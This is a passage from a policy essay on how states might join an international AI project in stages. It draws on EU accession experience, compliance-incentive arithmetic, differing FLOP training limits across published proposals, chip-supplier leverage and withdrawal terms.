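If Montenegro joins the EU in 2028, about 16 years will have passed since its talks opened. Slovenia took about as long to join CERN after applying. It signed its first cooperation agreement with ESA in 2008 and began negotiating full membership in 2024, according to European Spaceflight's *Slovenia Sign Agreement to Become 23rd ESA Member State*. The similar timing is a coincidence, but Slovenia's experience suggests that staged entry can be slow even when it doesn't require judicial reform.

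AI changes much faster than that. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months at an 80 per cent success rate. METR warned the same month, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued.

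If it did continue for the four years of the ladder, the tasks would become more than 2,700 times as long. If AI systems could do an hour's work when the state became an observer, they could do well over a year's work by the time it became a full member. This calculation is not a forecast, but even much slower growth would make many of the original conditions obsolete.

The compliance inequality was first worked out with membership worth 100, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a chance of entry that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 if the state complies. With those figures, complying is worth about 46 if entry is four years away and 13 if it is 16 years away. A government might discount the promise of an AI project more steeply, because it cannot know whether the project will still be ahead, or exist, in a few years. If the yearly factor is 0.6, complying is worth only 9 with a four-year wait, but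 42 with a one-year wait. The state therefore has to receive something substantial in its first year, so candidates in the ladder already get computing time.

Rapid progress could also make membership more valuable every year, so a government might be more patient than these figures suggest. But the same progress would make it more tempting to build a rival system while waiting.

Inspections would also have to be more frequent than the EU's main assessment of each candidate, which is published once a year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a state could build and start using an undeclared one between two annual reports.

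### Rules that keep changing

An AI project has no equivalent of the acquis for applicants to read in advance. Existing proposals differ even on the size of training run that a state should control, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations performed during training).

| Proposal | Limit on training outside the project or without permission |
|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
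| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Permission needed above 10^22; ban above 10^24 |
| Forethought (2026) | Permission needed above 10^27 |

A law using Forethought's limit would allow, without permission, training runs a thousand times larger than those Scher and colleagues would ban. The limits differ partly because Forethought wants a joint project to lead, while Scher and colleagues want development to stop. But Scher and colleagues also say nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous system. They chose a cautious figure, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that amount.

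A fixed limit would soon be too high, because better methods let developers get more from the same number of operations. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower their limit over time. A state that passed its law while a candidate might then have to ban something it had just allowed.

Such changes weaken the promise of entry. In the example of a four-year wait with a yearly factor of 0.9, complying was worth about 46. Suppose the government thinks a later change of rules may disqualify it. Its chance of entry after complying falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while its chance without complying stays at 0.1. Complying is then worth about 26, so a government that would lose 30 by complying would refuse.

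The project could reduce this risk by testing whether a state's regulator can enforce whatever limit currently applies. The state's law would refer to the project's limit rather than state a number, much as Switzerland's new agreements provide for the country to adopt EU rules as they change. The project could also promise that every new limit would bind its founders on the same day. North Macedonia had no such protection when Bulgaria added a demand that no existing member had to meet.

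Somebody would still have to set the limit. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, propose a treaty under which a technical body can change definitions, subject to veto by an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. In an emergency the technical body can act at once, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council objects. Larger amendments need the council's consensus. The other members can only make recommendations, so they would be rule-takers much like Norway, even though they had joined.

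The main advantage of that arrangement is speed. An EU-style vote of all the members on each technical change would be fairer to newcomers but probably too slow. The ladder lets partial participants vote on the budget and on uses of the models, but only full members vote on safety limits. This is an uncomfortable compromise, because a state would have to enforce those limits for several years before it could vote on them.

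Writing the conditions also involves a trade-off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a condition which accurately captures the risk is usually harder to verify. An inspector can count chips, but experts may disagree about whether a system is safe. The paper suggests creating a new organisation that would specify, after a fixed period, when governments may relax their limits. This is sensible for states already in an agreement, but a candidate would have to work towards conditions that nobody had written yet.

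### States the project cannot do without

An AI project may be unable to exclude a mid-sized state because it needs that state's chip factories, cheap electricity or data centres. Belfield lists the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as essential to making chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia as having plenty of cheap energy. He argues that such allies could withhold these resources to slow down a project run by the United States alone, or use them to build a project of their own.

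In the same example, suppose the government believes it will probably get in anyway, so its chance of entry without complying rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Complying is now worth about 20 instead of 46, so the government again refuses to accept a loss of 30.

Forethought avoids the problem by making four of these states founders. They would settle their terms at the start, when each side still needed the other's consent, and would never have to join in stages. This is realistic, but it would leave the project no later reward to influence them with. The project's best substitute would be to exchange benefits in small parts, such as a year's access to the models for a year's supply of chips.

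The state's threat can also be weaker than it looks. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could carry it out, since they rely on the United States for defence against China.

The project could largely avoid the problems that data centres pose. If it builds a large one in a candidate country, it gives that government a valuable asset to use as leverage. In the ladder, candidates use computers in other countries, and the project should put its own machines only where members can shut them down from abroad. Even then, a government could seize the building and the chips.

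Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to send its large chip clusters abroad or permanently disable them during that time. They admit that they know of little precedent for such a demand, and that North Korea kept its nuclear programme after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention stronger methods, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice, because members may need to respond quickly if an outsider starts to catch up, though a shorter period gives less protection to the states that stay.

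### What AI proposals offer late joiners

Existing proposals mostly divide the project itself into stages, and say less about how each state would move through it. Belfield's has five phases:

- governments and companies agree on a pilot;
- they train one leading model together;
- they invest more if it succeeds;
- they absorb other national and private projects;
- they negotiate with adversaries.

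The members would decide every one to two years whether to pay for the next generation of computers. This would let them build trust before they commit large sums. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, with its allies free to object or leave.

His model for dividing the benefits is the F-35 fighter program. Its partner countries belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. Tiers based on money are easy to administer, but they reward a rich state with careless regulators more than a poor one with strict regulators.

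Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as a plan. The United States and China begin with declarations, then exchange information about large AI systems and test ways of checking each other. The full treaty does not apply until the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. Other countries could join the early exchanges by filling in the same standard forms.

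If all the states in a treaty move through its stages together, a state that meets its obligations early has to wait for the others. Albania and Moldova both lost time because the EU had tied their progress to a neighbour's. Letting each state move through the stages separately avoids this, and could be combined with a common timetable for the project.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks the terms could become easier for later members. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring, so a small country would face lower costs when it joined. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would receive technical help. States that stayed out would be unable to buy advanced chips, and members would ban imports of AI services from those states.

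Abecassis and colleagues worry more about latecomers. They warn that states that start developing AI late risk lasting weakness as computing power, talent and influence concentrate elsewhere. The two views are compatible, because joining late may do little harm to a state that only wants safe access to AI but a lot of harm to one that wants to help decide how the technology develops.

### Why not admit everyone at once?

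A state that spends four years in staged accession remains at least partly outside the project during that time. The MIRI team argues that a single reckless project in such a state could undo everyone else's restraint. Outside states can also attract researchers who want to escape the rules, and their companies can undercut competitors that have to pay for safety.

Hausenloy and colleagues add that admitting another state may cost very little. If a joint project discovers a new drug, for example, it can share the formula with 150 countries almost as cheaply as with ten. They also argue that a ban on advanced AI development outside the project works only if it covers everyone, and that poorer countries would suffer from dangerous AI without having had any say in it.

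The usual objection to admitting a state before it has changed is that the club loses its influence over that state, and the EU's experience with Hungary and Poland supports this. The objection is weaker for an AI project that keeps its models on its own computers, because it can switch off a state's access after admitting it. Security is a better objection, because every new member brings more people who could steal or leak the training methods, and suspending a member would not undo a theft or leak.

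This is why Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but only a few join the most advanced research, and would vet even the project's finished research before sharing it with the states that had signed up. The ladder could adopt most of this with one change. Any state that declared its data centres and accepted the training limit would automatically become an observer, without a vote, and get access to hosted models immediately. The later steps would still control access to the methods and the key.

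This change would probably improve the design, since the project needs restraint from everyone immediately but does not need to share its secrets quickly. The members would also give up very little, because they can withdraw everything an observer receives. Its weakness is that the states with the fewest chips would have the most reason to accept. A government that already owned enough chips to train a dangerous model might not give up that option in exchange for access to someone else's model.
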